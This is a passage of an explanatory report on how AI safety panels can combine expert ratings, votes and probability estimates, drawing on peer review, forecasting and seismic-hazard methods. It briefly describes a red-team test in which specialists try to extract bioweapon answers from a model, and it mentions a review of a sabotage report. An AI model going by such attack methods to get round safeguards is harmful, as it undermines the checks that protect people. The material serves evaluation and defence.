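| 1 (veto) | 97% | 30% | 43 | 30 |
| 2 | 84% | 4% | 83 | 11 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.4% | 208 | 19 |
| 4 (majority) | 29% | 0.02% | 352 | 32 |

A majority vote catches fewer dangers than one expert working alone. Requiring two objections catches twice as many dangers as a single expert does and raises slightly fewer false alarms. A veto, where one expert's objection is enough, does the least overall harm when a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a delay, but requiring two objections does less harm than a veto when the ratio is below about 37.

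A majority vote fails here even though each expert is right about 92% of the time, a rate that is high mostly because most systems are safe. This may seem to contradict Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if independent voters are each right more often than not, a majority vote gets closer to perfect as the group grows. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) points out that the theorem ignores the difference between misses and false alarms. It shows that the share of objections needed should lie between the experts' false-alarm rate and their hit rate, here 5% and 40%. A majority requires more than 50%, so a larger panel catches fewer dangers, and one with 21 experts would catch only 17%. If any one of the 21 could veto a system, the panel would block 66% of safe systems. The number of objections needed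 should therefore rise with the size of the panel.

Shared blind spots weaken the case for a veto. Suppose every expert misses the same 30% of dangers, but each still catches 40% of all dangers. The veto then catches 70% of dangers instead of 97%. A majority vote catches 46% instead of 29%, because the experts' detections are concentrated on the same dangers.

A veto also gives a lot of power to the most cautious person on the panel. A sensible compromise is to let one objection pause the release while someone checks the reason, and to let two block it. Anthropic's April rule for its higher weapons threshold was stricter about what counts as a warning, requiring a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts. Whether a third is the right share depends on how often one expert would recognise the danger, which the ratings alone don't show.

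### Can a model correct for harsh or careless experts?

The simplest correction subtracts each expert's average from that expert's scores. If everyone scores the same systems, this doesn't change the ranking, because every system's average moves by the same amount. It also makes a fixed danger threshold useless, since every expert's average becomes zero. The correction can help only when experts score different batches, as reviewers do at a conference.

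Even then, correcting for how harsh each reviewer is requires many scores per reviewer. At NeurIPS in 2014, 1,474 reviewers gave about 6,000 scores, or roughly four each. Cortes and Lawrence's variance estimates imply that 46% of the variation in raw scores reflected quality that reviewers agreed on. Subtracting each reviewer's average would have cut that share to about 38%, because an average of four scores depends more on which papers the reviewer was given than on how harsh the reviewer is. Each reviewer would have needed about 12 papers for this correction to help. Cortes and Lawrence instead used a statistical model that makes only a partial correction when a reviewer has few scores.

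Experience at another machine learning conference fits this calculation. In *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022) quote the conference's 2012 program chair, John Langford, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". In their simulation, a similar correction helped even when each reviewer scored only three papers. But they assumed that reviewers' harshness varied half as much as the papers' quality, whereas at NeurIPS it varied less than a fifth as much.

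**Harshness.** A *many-facet Rasch model* estimates experts' harshness and the systems' danger together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to study ratings of hate speech. For ratings of danger, the model would be:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the chance that an expert gives a score of k, and θ is how dangerous the system is. δ is how hard it is to score highly on the criterion, α is how reluctant the expert is to give high scores, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. On a yes-or-no question where θ is 1 and δ and τ are 0, an expert with an α of 0 says "dangerous" 73% of the time, while one with an α of 2 says it 27% of the time.

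The model can also reveal a faulty scale. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI raters agreed well on a question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), although its five answer options didn't work as an ordered scale.

A Rasch model needs shared cases to link the experts. Without them, an expert's low scores could reflect either a reluctance to give high scores or a safer batch of cases. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, a study of a British medical exam, linked all the examiners across 142,030 marks. When the researchers used only two sittings of the exam, the data from one pair of sittings split into 19 unconnected groups.

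There is no firm rule about how much overlap is enough. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* cites advice that two tests should share at least five raters and five tasks, but its own results suggest that fewer can work. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* cites guidance that 7% of the data is enough, but calls the evidence for it very sparse. Estimating an expert's α to within one unit also takes at least 16 yes-or-no ratings, by the formula that Stanford AIMS Lab gives for Rasch estimates. A one-unit difference can change a 50% chance of a "dangerous" rating to 73%.

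Standard Rasch models also assume that an expert is equally harsh on every case, so an expert who is harsh only on thinly argued safety cases would still distort the results. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic and adds that harshness may change as a rater works through a sequence.

The Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each expert makes each kind of mistake, without using an answer key. Dawid and Skene introduced it in 1979 to work out patients' true answers from conflicting records. The usual method starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote. It estimates each expert's error rates from those answers, uses the rates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

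*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the joint answers of three raters can be enough, in principle, to identify the error rates. In practice, the model needs many cases. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the full version has L(L − 1) error rates per rater for L categories and often overfits small datasets. Seven experts using a scale from 0 to 4 would have 140 error rates in total. Even for a yes-or-no verdict with known answers, estimating a 40% hit rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 dangerous cases. If 5% of systems are dangerous, getting that many cases would require testing about 1,800 systems.

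The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that experts err independently once the true answer is fixed. If six experts share a false assumption and the seventh doesn't, the model will probably rate the seventh as the unreliable one. In one of Kohli's tests, it was right 70.7% of the time, while a plain majority vote was right 72.0%.

**More experts or more scenarios?** A *generalizability study* doesn't correct anyone's scores. It measures where the variation comes from, so that the organisers can decide what to collect next. The error in a system's average score, for ranking purposes, is:

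error variance = V_scenario / n_s + V_expert / n_e + V_rest / (n_s · n_e)

V_scenario measures how much the ranking of systems changes between scenarios, V_expert measures how much it changes between experts, and V_rest covers everything else. The numbers of scenarios and experts are n_s and n_e. As with the ICC, reliability is the variance of the real differences between systems divided by the total.

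Suppose the real differences have a variance of 1, and the three components are 2, 0.5 and 2. With 12 ratings per system, four experts who each rate three scenarios reach a reliability of 0.51, while two experts who each rate six reach 0.57. With only three scenarios, even an unlimited number of experts would not raise reliability above 0.60. A developer in this position should write more scenarios before recruiting more experts.

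Estimating these components takes many systems. With four systems, even if there were no rating error, the true variance between systems could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. With 30 systems, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 1.8 times the estimate.

| Method | Overlap needed | Rough number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting averages | None, if the batches are comparable | 12 per expert, if scores vary as at NeurIPS |
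| Many-facet Rasch | Shared cases that link all the experts | At least 16 yes-or-no ratings per expert |
| Dawid–Skene | At least three experts who share cases | 90 dangerous cases |
| Generalizability study | Several experts who rate the same scenarios for the same systems | 30 systems |

A typical AI safety panel doesn't meet these requirements. The three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 had no scenario in common, and the AI Safety Index has plenty of overlap but rates only nine companies. These statistical models are better suited to panels that rate many short transcripts. The three psychiatrists who each rated 360 chatbot replies, for example, produced enough data to estimate how harsh each of them was. A developer could collect similar data by asking returning experts to rate a few old transcripts, unlabelled, alongside those from each new AI model.

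### When to push probabilities further from the average

When experts give probabilities, their average may not be extreme enough. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) explains why with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on another flip at 2/3. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4.

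*Extremizing* corrects for this by pushing the average away from one half. A common formula is:

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the average and a is greater than 1. In the coin example, an a of about 1.58 turns 2/3 into 3/4. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its assumptions, a small push is more likely to help than to harm, though it can do either.

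Averaging experts' probabilities and then moving the result further from 50% makes it too extreme when the experts have the same evidence. Suppose two experts start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each sees one flip land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. Their combined estimate should be 3/4 if they saw different flips, but only 2/3 if they saw the same one. Members of a safety panel usually read the same dossier, so their agreement often reflects shared evidence.

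One half can also be the wrong point to push away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues for pushing away from the base rate, how often the event happens in general. Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous and two experts each put the danger of one system at 20% because they have seen something that worries them. Extremizing away from one half with an a of 2 lowers the estimate to 6%. If their evidence were independent, the right answer would be 54%, and if they had seen exactly the same evidence, it would be 20%.

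For rare dangers, the usual formula therefore makes a panel less cautious. When a is 2, it turns an average of 2% into 0.04%. Under the earlier rule that a developer should release a system only if the chance of danger is below 1%, the developer would now release a system it would otherwise have withheld, without any new evidence. A safety panel should not adjust its average unless it has a record of past forecasts from which to estimate both a and the base rate.

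### Reporting spread and dissent

The scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 have the same mean and median as the seven scores in the earlier example, but include no 4. A developer who saw only the combined score couldn't tell the two panels apart. With so few experts, the organisers can publish every score.

The spread of scores is also a rough guide to how far to trust a verdict. In Kohli's main test, the majority verdict of the nine AI judges was right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed and 63.1% when at least one disagreed. A margin of error calculated from the spread will usually be too small, because it leaves out any error that all the judges share.

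Publishing only the combined scores also prevents others from reanalysing the individual ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes that dataset creators commonly collect three to five ratings per item and release only the combined label. Publishing the individual ratings, with a code for each rater, would let later researchers estimate how harshly each rater scores or try a different voting rule.

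Any expert whose verdict differs from the panel's should write down why, because readers can't tell the reason from the scores alone. The expert who gave the 4 might have found a route to harm that the others missed, or might have misread the scale. The developer should reply in writing before releasing the system, and a later panel can then check both the objection and the reply.

Publishing this much may reveal which expert said what. Ding and colleagues show that even correcting scores for reviewers' harshness can reveal who reviewed what, if outsiders know which reviewers are strict and see a decision that the raw scores don't explain. If a panel has seven named specialists, their colleagues could probably tell who wrote a detailed dissent. The organisers could leave names off the scores and let dissenters choose whether to sign, but before the panel starts work, they should tell the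 experts what will be made public.

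## Does discussion make a panel more accurate or only more unanimous?

Averages and votes treat each expert's score as fixed, but most panels talk before they settle on their scores. Discussion usually brings the scores closer together, though it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In the mock grant panels, members of the same panel largely agreed after discussion, while different panels still disagreed with each other.

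### How talk changes a judgment

Discussion can improve a judgment by spreading information. One expert may know that a test was faulty, or notice that a colleague has misread the question. But experts can also come to agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who drop their own view because they assume others know more from those who drop it because disagreeing with the group is uncomfortable. Discussion can also cause *anchoring*, in which the first number mentioned pulls later estimates towards it.

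Panelists can revise their estimates in the same way whether they learned something from the discussion or deferred to others. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle, Smith and colleagues asked people to explain why they had revised their predictions about scientific studies. One participant went from 70% to 50% after the discussion revealed a mismatch between a study's sample size and its reported statistics. Another raised a lower bound because others in the group knew the field better and sounded more confident. Deferring to them may have been sensible, but it added no new evidence to the group's judgment.

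Experiments have had mixed results. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes a guessing game in which people in groups of six estimated a proportion, then revised their guesses twice under the influence of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first revision and to 9.8 after the second.

The teenagers in *Adolescents show collective intelligence* made an estimate alone, discussed it in a group, agreed on a group answer and then answered alone again. Members of the same group gave similar answers after the discussion but not before. Only 76 of the 147 participants finished closer to the truth than they had started. The group answer was closer to the truth than the first estimates of 96 participants, so some members did not improve on their first estimate even though their group had.

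Whether social influence improves accuracy seems to depend on the group and the question. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on how far a few people dominate the exchange and how the initial estimates are distributed. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a group that starts out biased can move towards the most common answers and end up clustered more tightly around a wrong one.

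### When the experts improve but the panel doesn't

Individual errors can fall, as they did in the guessing game, without the panel's combined answer improving. In Kahneman's formula, average squared error is bias² plus noise². On a single question, the bias is the error of the panel's average and the noise is the spread of the experts' estimates, so if the estimates move closer together, individual errors shrink on average even when the panel's average stays the same.

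Suppose three experts put the chance that a system is dangerous at 20%, 50% and 80%, and it turns out to be dangerous. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The panel's average estimate, 50%, has a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three estimates.

If the three experts then talk and all settle on 50%, each has a squared error of 0.25. They have improved on average, but the organisers could have got the same 50% by averaging the private estimates. The final estimates also no longer show that one expert had said 80%.

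*Compromising improves forecasting* separates accuracy from agreement in data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, by scoring both each person's forecast and the average forecast of each team. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that people's estimates improved by a similar amount whether they saw everyone's estimates or only the average. This suggests that much of the individual gain comes from moving towards the middle, which a panel can do by calculating the average, without discussion. Discussion is worth the experts' time only if it also makes the average more accurate.

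### Three ways to organise a discussion

**Delphi** replaces face-to-face debate with anonymous rounds:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert keeps or revises the original answers.
4. The organisers repeat the feedback and revision, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

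Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a famous name, and no one speaks first. But experts can still see what the majority thinks, so some pressure to conform remains.

**IDEA** is a modified Delphi whose name stands for its four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert reads the evidence alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. *Discuss.* The group compares estimates and reasons, usually with a facilitator.
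3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second set of values.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, often with a plain average, though they can give more weight to experts with better records.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and nobody has to agree at the end. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) explain in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* that combining the estimates mathematically helps control groupthink. Asking for low and high values is supposed to reduce overconfidence by making experts consider counter-arguments, although Fraser and colleagues acknowledge some evidence against this. Because experts give private estimates before and after the discussion, the organisers can measure what it changed.

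**SSHAC** takes its name from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which devised it for estimating earthquake hazard at nuclear sites. Its original report, *Recommendations for PSHA*, notes that disagreement between experts had led to disputes about how much shaking a plant should be built to withstand. A review for the US National Academies highlights the committee's finding that earlier studies had reached seriously different results even though competent specialists had worked from the same or similar data. Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018), in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, provide more recent guidance. In outline, a full study works like this:

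1. A team collects the data and the rival models, and questions the specialists who defend them.
2. The team builds a *logic tree*, with a branch for each defensible interpretation and a weight for how credible it is.
3. Independent reviewers follow the work and check whether the tree leaves out a defensible view.
4. The team calculates the hazard along every branch and reports the spread as well as the average.

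The experts' job is to represent what the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls the "center, body, and range" of informed technical opinion. Under this standard, a unanimous panel has failed if it ignores a view that well-informed outsiders could defend. Suppose one model of a fault implies a damaging earthquake once in 1,000 years and another implies one once in 10,000 years, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted average is about once in 2,700 years, but a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know the models differ tenfold.

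Two teams could still disagree about which views are defensible, and damaging earthquakes are too rare for anyone to learn soon which team was right. So the long use of SSHAC at critical facilities is better evidence that regulators find it workable than that its estimates are accurate.

### Testing IDEA on research findings

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, used IDEA to estimate whether published research findings would *replicate*, meaning that a repeat of the study would find a statistically significant result in the same direction. Participants read a finding and estimated the chance that it would replicate. Other researchers repeated the study, either before or after the estimates were made, so the estimates could be checked against the result.

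In the test by Wintle and colleagues, five groups of five people assessed the same 25 findings. They had roughly 15 minutes to read about each finding and 15 minutes to discuss it. After discussion, 20 of the 25 participants were more accurate overall. Their squared errors fell by an average of 0.03, which is a modest gain given that always answering 50% would produce a squared error of 0.25.

Discussion made Wintle and colleagues' groups slightly more accurate as well as more unanimous. Of the 625 individual judgments, 254 improved by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 got worse by an average of 11, and 250 stayed the same, for a net improvement of about 3 points per judgment. If group members had only moved to their group's average, the shifts towards the truth and away from it would have cancelled out. Because each finding either replicated or didn't, the average estimate must have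 moved towards the truth by the same 3 points.

The average of all 25 participants' estimates was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings, or 84%. A shift of about 3 points moves the average across 50% only when it is already close, so most of the 84% probably came from what the participants knew beforehand and from averaging. Surveys without discussion had scored between 58% and 86% on the sets of studies these findings came from.

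Fraser and colleagues urge caution about the 84% because most of the findings and participants came from psychology, and some participants may already have known the results. The facilitators asked anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of that discussion, but those participants could still enter the right answer.

A later test avoided this problem by using findings that nobody had yet tried to replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced researchers with beginners, mostly undergraduates, on 29 findings. The table shows how often their estimates were on the correct side of 50%.

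| | Individuals before discussion | Individuals after | Group averages before discussion | Group averages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 64% | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| Beginners | 68% | 69% | 59% | 66% |

Averaging before discussion seems to have helped the experienced participants and hurt the beginners. Discussion then seems to have hurt the experienced participants and helped the beginners. None of this is strong evidence, since the experienced groups' drop from 69% to 64% amounts to three fewer correct verdicts out of 58.

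Neither kind of group clearly beat the simple rule of predicting that every finding would replicate, which would have been right for 19 of the 29 findings, or 66%. Another research team surveyed people about the same findings without group discussion, and the average answer was right 72% of the time. That team also set starting prices for a prediction market from the original studies' p-values (a standard measure of statistical evidence), and those prices were right 76% of the time.

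IDEA did show skill on a wider range of research. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares repliCATS with Replication Markets, a project that used surveys and let people trade bets on the outcomes. On 37 replications, repliCATS was right 68% of the time and the markets 73%. Both did much better than a coin toss, which is roughly the right baseline because 49% of 164 papers replicated in the same research programme, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). If one finding replicated and another didn't, either method had about a 76% chance of giving the first a higher probability. On this evidence, structured discussion works, but no better than a market whose traders never have to explain their bets. Its main advantage may be that it produces written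 reasons, which a safety panel would need anyway.

In the study by Wintle and colleagues, participants who rated their own expertise lowest gained the most from discussion. A panel that combines virologists with security engineers might therefore gain more from discussion than a panel of only virologists, if the less expert members defer on the right points.

### Asking experts how dangerous AI is

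Most questions about AI risk can't be settled by replication, so researchers have used the same protocols on them without being able to score the answers. The largest such exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that began with 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, but each rated only the ones they were familiar with, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

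Saeri and colleagues report that the experts still diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and describe these as disagreements that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves". For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was at least 10% if nobody took extra precautions. The highest average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That interval measures the uncertainty in the average and is a poor guide to how much individual experts differed.

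That lasting disagreement is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that two rounds of feedback did not pressure everyone into agreeing. But the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers at the start of a new round, which made it easy to leave them unchanged and could have affected the result. And if the 58 people who dropped out were more likely to hold unusual views, their departure would have made the panel look more united.

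Saeri and colleagues have doubts about their panel's numbers. The experts know about AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't. Experts may also have imagined different routes to catastrophe, or different precautions, when they answered the same question.

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has used IDEA on the narrower problem of what a test score implies about real harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could create working malware with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The organisers told them the chance without a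 model was 25%.

The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion. After the organisers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, seven experts' answers remained for the first two puzzles and five for the rest. Murray and colleagues published every estimate, so we can calculate the spread before and after discussion. The figures below are in percentage points, and the range is the gap between a group's highest and lowest estimates.

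| Time the fastest human team took | Range in Group A | Range in Group B | Gap between the groups' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 8 → 1 | 50 → 5 | 12 → 1 |
| 42 minutes | 20 → 10 | 5 → 1 | 16 → 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 20 → 13 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 20 → 5 | 3 → 0 | 18 → 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 10 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 33 → 34 |

On the easiest puzzle, discussion seems to have corrected a mistake. One member of Group B started at 75%, far above everyone else, and came down to 30%, probably after realising what the question meant. On the two hardest puzzles, answers converged within each group, but the groups stayed far apart or moved further apart, much as the grant panels did.

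Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle. These arguments probably carried over from one puzzle to the next, so the "before" figures for the later puzzles were not fully independent. On the last puzzle, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. The gap could also reflect who happened to be in which group, since each had only two or three people by then.

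Murray and colleagues call the study a pilot and list several weaknesses. The sample was small, the experts had little time, and some felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed their estimates upwards. The question was also ambiguous about whether the model had to solve a puzzle reliably or only once.

SaferAI's later work deals with some of these problems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* spreads the two rounds of estimates over a longer period and lets experts answer in their own time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse (2025)* applies this approach with nine cybersecurity experts, whom it describes as a convenience sample. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single model of ransomware attacks and give an uncertainty range and a rationale for each one. Experts who tire under this heavy workload may start to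 copy their previous answers or drift towards the group's.

More time might not have led Groups A and B to agree, because they disagreed about what the puzzles measure. For the puzzle that took humans about four hours, Group A's final average was 58% and Group B's was 33%. The average across all five remaining experts was 48%, a figure none of them had proposed. It also depends on how the experts happened to be split, with three in Group A and two in Group B. With two in Group A and three in Group B, the same group averages would have given 43%.

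A SSHAC-style report would include both estimates, about 58% if skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks and about 33% if it doesn't. It would also show the developer what to test next. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring uplift more directly. A trial with a realistic task could show which group was closer to the truth, while another hour of discussion might only have made each group more certain.

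## Do detailed rubrics and rater training reduce disagreement?

Experts can score the same system differently because they judge different things or because they use the scale differently. The cybersecurity experts disagreed about what hacking puzzles measure, while NIH reviewers differed in how they turned a list of weaknesses into a number. A good rubric addresses both problems by defining what the experts judge and what each point on the scale means.

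### Rewriting a vague criterion

If a panel scores the statement "safeguards are adequate" from 0 to 3, one expert may judge the filters that block dangerous questions, while another judges the security that stops thieves from copying the model. The word "adequate" also combines two judgments, how strong the safeguards are and how strong they need to be.

A clearer criterion would be how well the safeguards stop a skilled user from getting help with a biological weapon. The organisers could base the scale on a standard test in which five outside specialists each spend 40 hours trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions.

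| Score | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | The specialists got full answers to five or more questions |
| 1 | They got full answers to between one and four questions |
| 2 | They got no full answers, but the developer's monitoring missed at least one specialist |
| 3 | They got no full answers, and the monitoring flagged all five specialists |

If nobody has tested a safeguard, the experts should record "no evidence" instead of a score of 0, because untested safeguards and broken ones need different responses.

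The new scale doesn't cover theft of the model, and a score of 3 doesn't show that the safeguards will withstand attacks invented later. A developer whose monitoring caught every successful attack within minutes gets a 1, and so does one that noticed nothing. Experts still have to decide what counts as a full answer, though that is a smaller question than whether safeguards are adequate. The scale also doesn't set a pass mark. A 1 might be good enough for a model with little ability in biology, while a 3 might be too low for one that rivals the best specialists.

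Evaluators can also define scale points by their consequences. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR rated the reasoning behind each claim as "sufficient", "non-critical" or "critical". A "critical" rating meant a problem serious enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Readers can see why such a rating matters, but two reviewers who find the same problem could still disagree about whether it changes the conclusion.

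### How scale calibration works

Experts need practice even with a clear rubric, so scale calibration usually starts with practice cases that already have agreed scores. Suppose the agreed scores for six cases are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a new expert gives 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The expert is half a point too harsh on average, but only because they scored the three cases with the strongest safeguards one point too low. A simple statistical correction would add half a point to all of the expert's scores, making the three correct ones wrong. Feedback gives the expert a chance to learn why they misjudged the stronger cases.

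Experts' scoring can also drift after training. The old, unlabelled cases that help to measure harshness can be used to detect this, but a one-point change on a single case is weak evidence of drift. If an expert's repeated scores for the same case have a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Over nine old cases, the average change has a standard error of about 0.24, so an average drop of half a point would probably be real drift.

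The main risk of calibration is that the people who set the agreed scores may share a bias. Training would then pass that bias on to every expert, making the panel more reliable but no more accurate. Having two groups set the scores separately would at least show where the "right" answer is disputed.

Panels that calibrate themselves can end up with different scales. Pier and colleagues recorded 71 occasions in their mock grant panels when reviewers explained their own scores or challenged someone else's. On one panel, three reviewers each announced a final score of 4 (1 is best) for an application called "Molloy". After the chair pointed out that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was "a very high score", all three changed to 5. That panel's final score for Molloy was 50, while another panel gave it 30.

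Reviewers changed their scores more often on panels where they challenged one another more, although four panels are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes. Pier and colleagues suggest that every panel in a field could score the same standard applications as a benchmark. AI safety panels could do this with two or three old safety cases, and the scores would also show whether one panel was harsher than another.

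### Does training work?

The most direct evidence is a randomised trial by Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), *Grant Peer Review*. They recruited 75 public health professors and showed some of them an 11-minute video about NIH's scoring scale. The professors then scored four one-line descriptions of proposals. One described a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, which should get a 5.

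| | With the video | Without the video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 74% | 35% |
| Reliability of one rater (ICC) | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ICC | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.96 |

These are large gains for 11 minutes' work, though the size of the reliability gain is very uncertain because there were only four descriptions. The task was also much easier than real reviewing. The descriptions came word for word from NIH's scoring guide, and the video had just explained what each score meant. The professors couldn't look at the guide while they answered, so the trial partly tested their memory. Printing the guide on the scoring sheet might have helped just as much. Sattler and colleagues say their results are probably a best case, since nobody had to read a proposal or decide whether a weakness was moderate or major.

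The trial's most useful finding may be that experienced reviewers were no more accurate than novices, although they had served on an average of 19 panels and felt more familiar with the scale. Without the video, both groups were too generous to the weaker proposals. Sattler and colleagues suggest that academics may carry over habits from marking students, where 50% is a fail. The middle of NIH's scale means "good". AI safety experts who move between organisations with different scales could make the same kind of mistake.

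Training has achieved less on realistic material. In Germany, physicians review one another's reports on whether people are fit to work. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a manual for these reviews. Its developers tested and revised the manual and trained the physicians who used it, but the physicians still reached only "fair" agreement on the main criterion. The physicians all thought that calibration could bring their judgments closer together, and the developers recommend repeated workshops in which everyone judges the same reports and compares the results with reference reviews. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* describes a three-day course, developed by German pension insurers, in which groups of up to 12 physicians practise on medical reports.

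The effects of training can also fade. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial at the BMJ in which reviewers who used a self-taught package found more errors in papers, but the improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. Reviewers who attended a workshop did not clearly improve.

*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The researchers offered AI-written suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews. The revised reviews were more informative, but that doesn't show that reviewers' scores agreed more.

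Training seems good at teaching raters what the numbers mean. There is much less evidence that it makes them agree about how serious a flaw is. The psychiatrists disagreed about chatbot replies even after training together on a shared rubric for 90 minutes.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

Experts may also form an overall impression early and then score every criterion to match it. Kahneman, Sibony and Dan Lovallo designed the *mediating assessments protocol* to prevent this. They explain it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, using business decisions such as whether to buy another company. A safety panel could adapt it as follows:

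1. Before looking at the evidence, the panel chooses a handful of criteria, such as the quality of the tests, the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the monitoring.
2. Experts score each criterion separately, using only the evidence about it and without seeing one another's scores.
3. The panel discusses the criteria one at a time, and nobody gives an opinion on the system as a whole.
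4. The panel looks at all the scores together, discusses the overall verdict and votes.

The panel can stop early if it finds something decisive, such as accounting fraud when reviewing a company purchase, or proof that the developer trained the model on the test answers when reviewing an AI system.

The protocol's designers advise against giving the criteria fixed weights, because executives dislike mechanical rules and the criteria may interact. They recommend first checking any criterion that could decide the outcome by itself. This suits safety cases, where excellent monitoring can't make up for a worthless test if the argument depends entirely on that test. But without weights, two panels with identical scores could reach opposite verdicts. The protocol would at least show that they disagreed about how to combine the scores, not about the evidence for each criterion.

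Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from job interviews. Dozens of studies have found that hiring decisions are more accurate when interviewers rate specific traits before giving an overall opinion. Kahneman developed an early version for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, including punctuality and sense of duty, and the average score predicted recruits' later performance better than the interviewers' old overall ratings had. The intuitive judgment interviewers made after scoring the six traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

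This is good evidence about hiring, where employers can later see how people perform, but weaker evidence about safety panels. It also concerns accuracy more than agreement between panels. For strategic decisions, the designers cite a venture capital firm whose staff believe the protocol improved some of their investments. The designers acknowledge that its quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

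The same firm rates founders by comparing them with named founders it already knows, instead of grading them A, B or C. A safety panel could similarly compare a new safety case with older ones. Panelists may agree more easily on comparisons than on absolute scores, but comparisons can't show whether even the best safety case is good enough.

### What does "low" risk mean?

Many panels report their conclusions in words, and people can agree on a word while disagreeing about the risk. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, Kent and a group of colleagues approved a report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent later asked the colleagues what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

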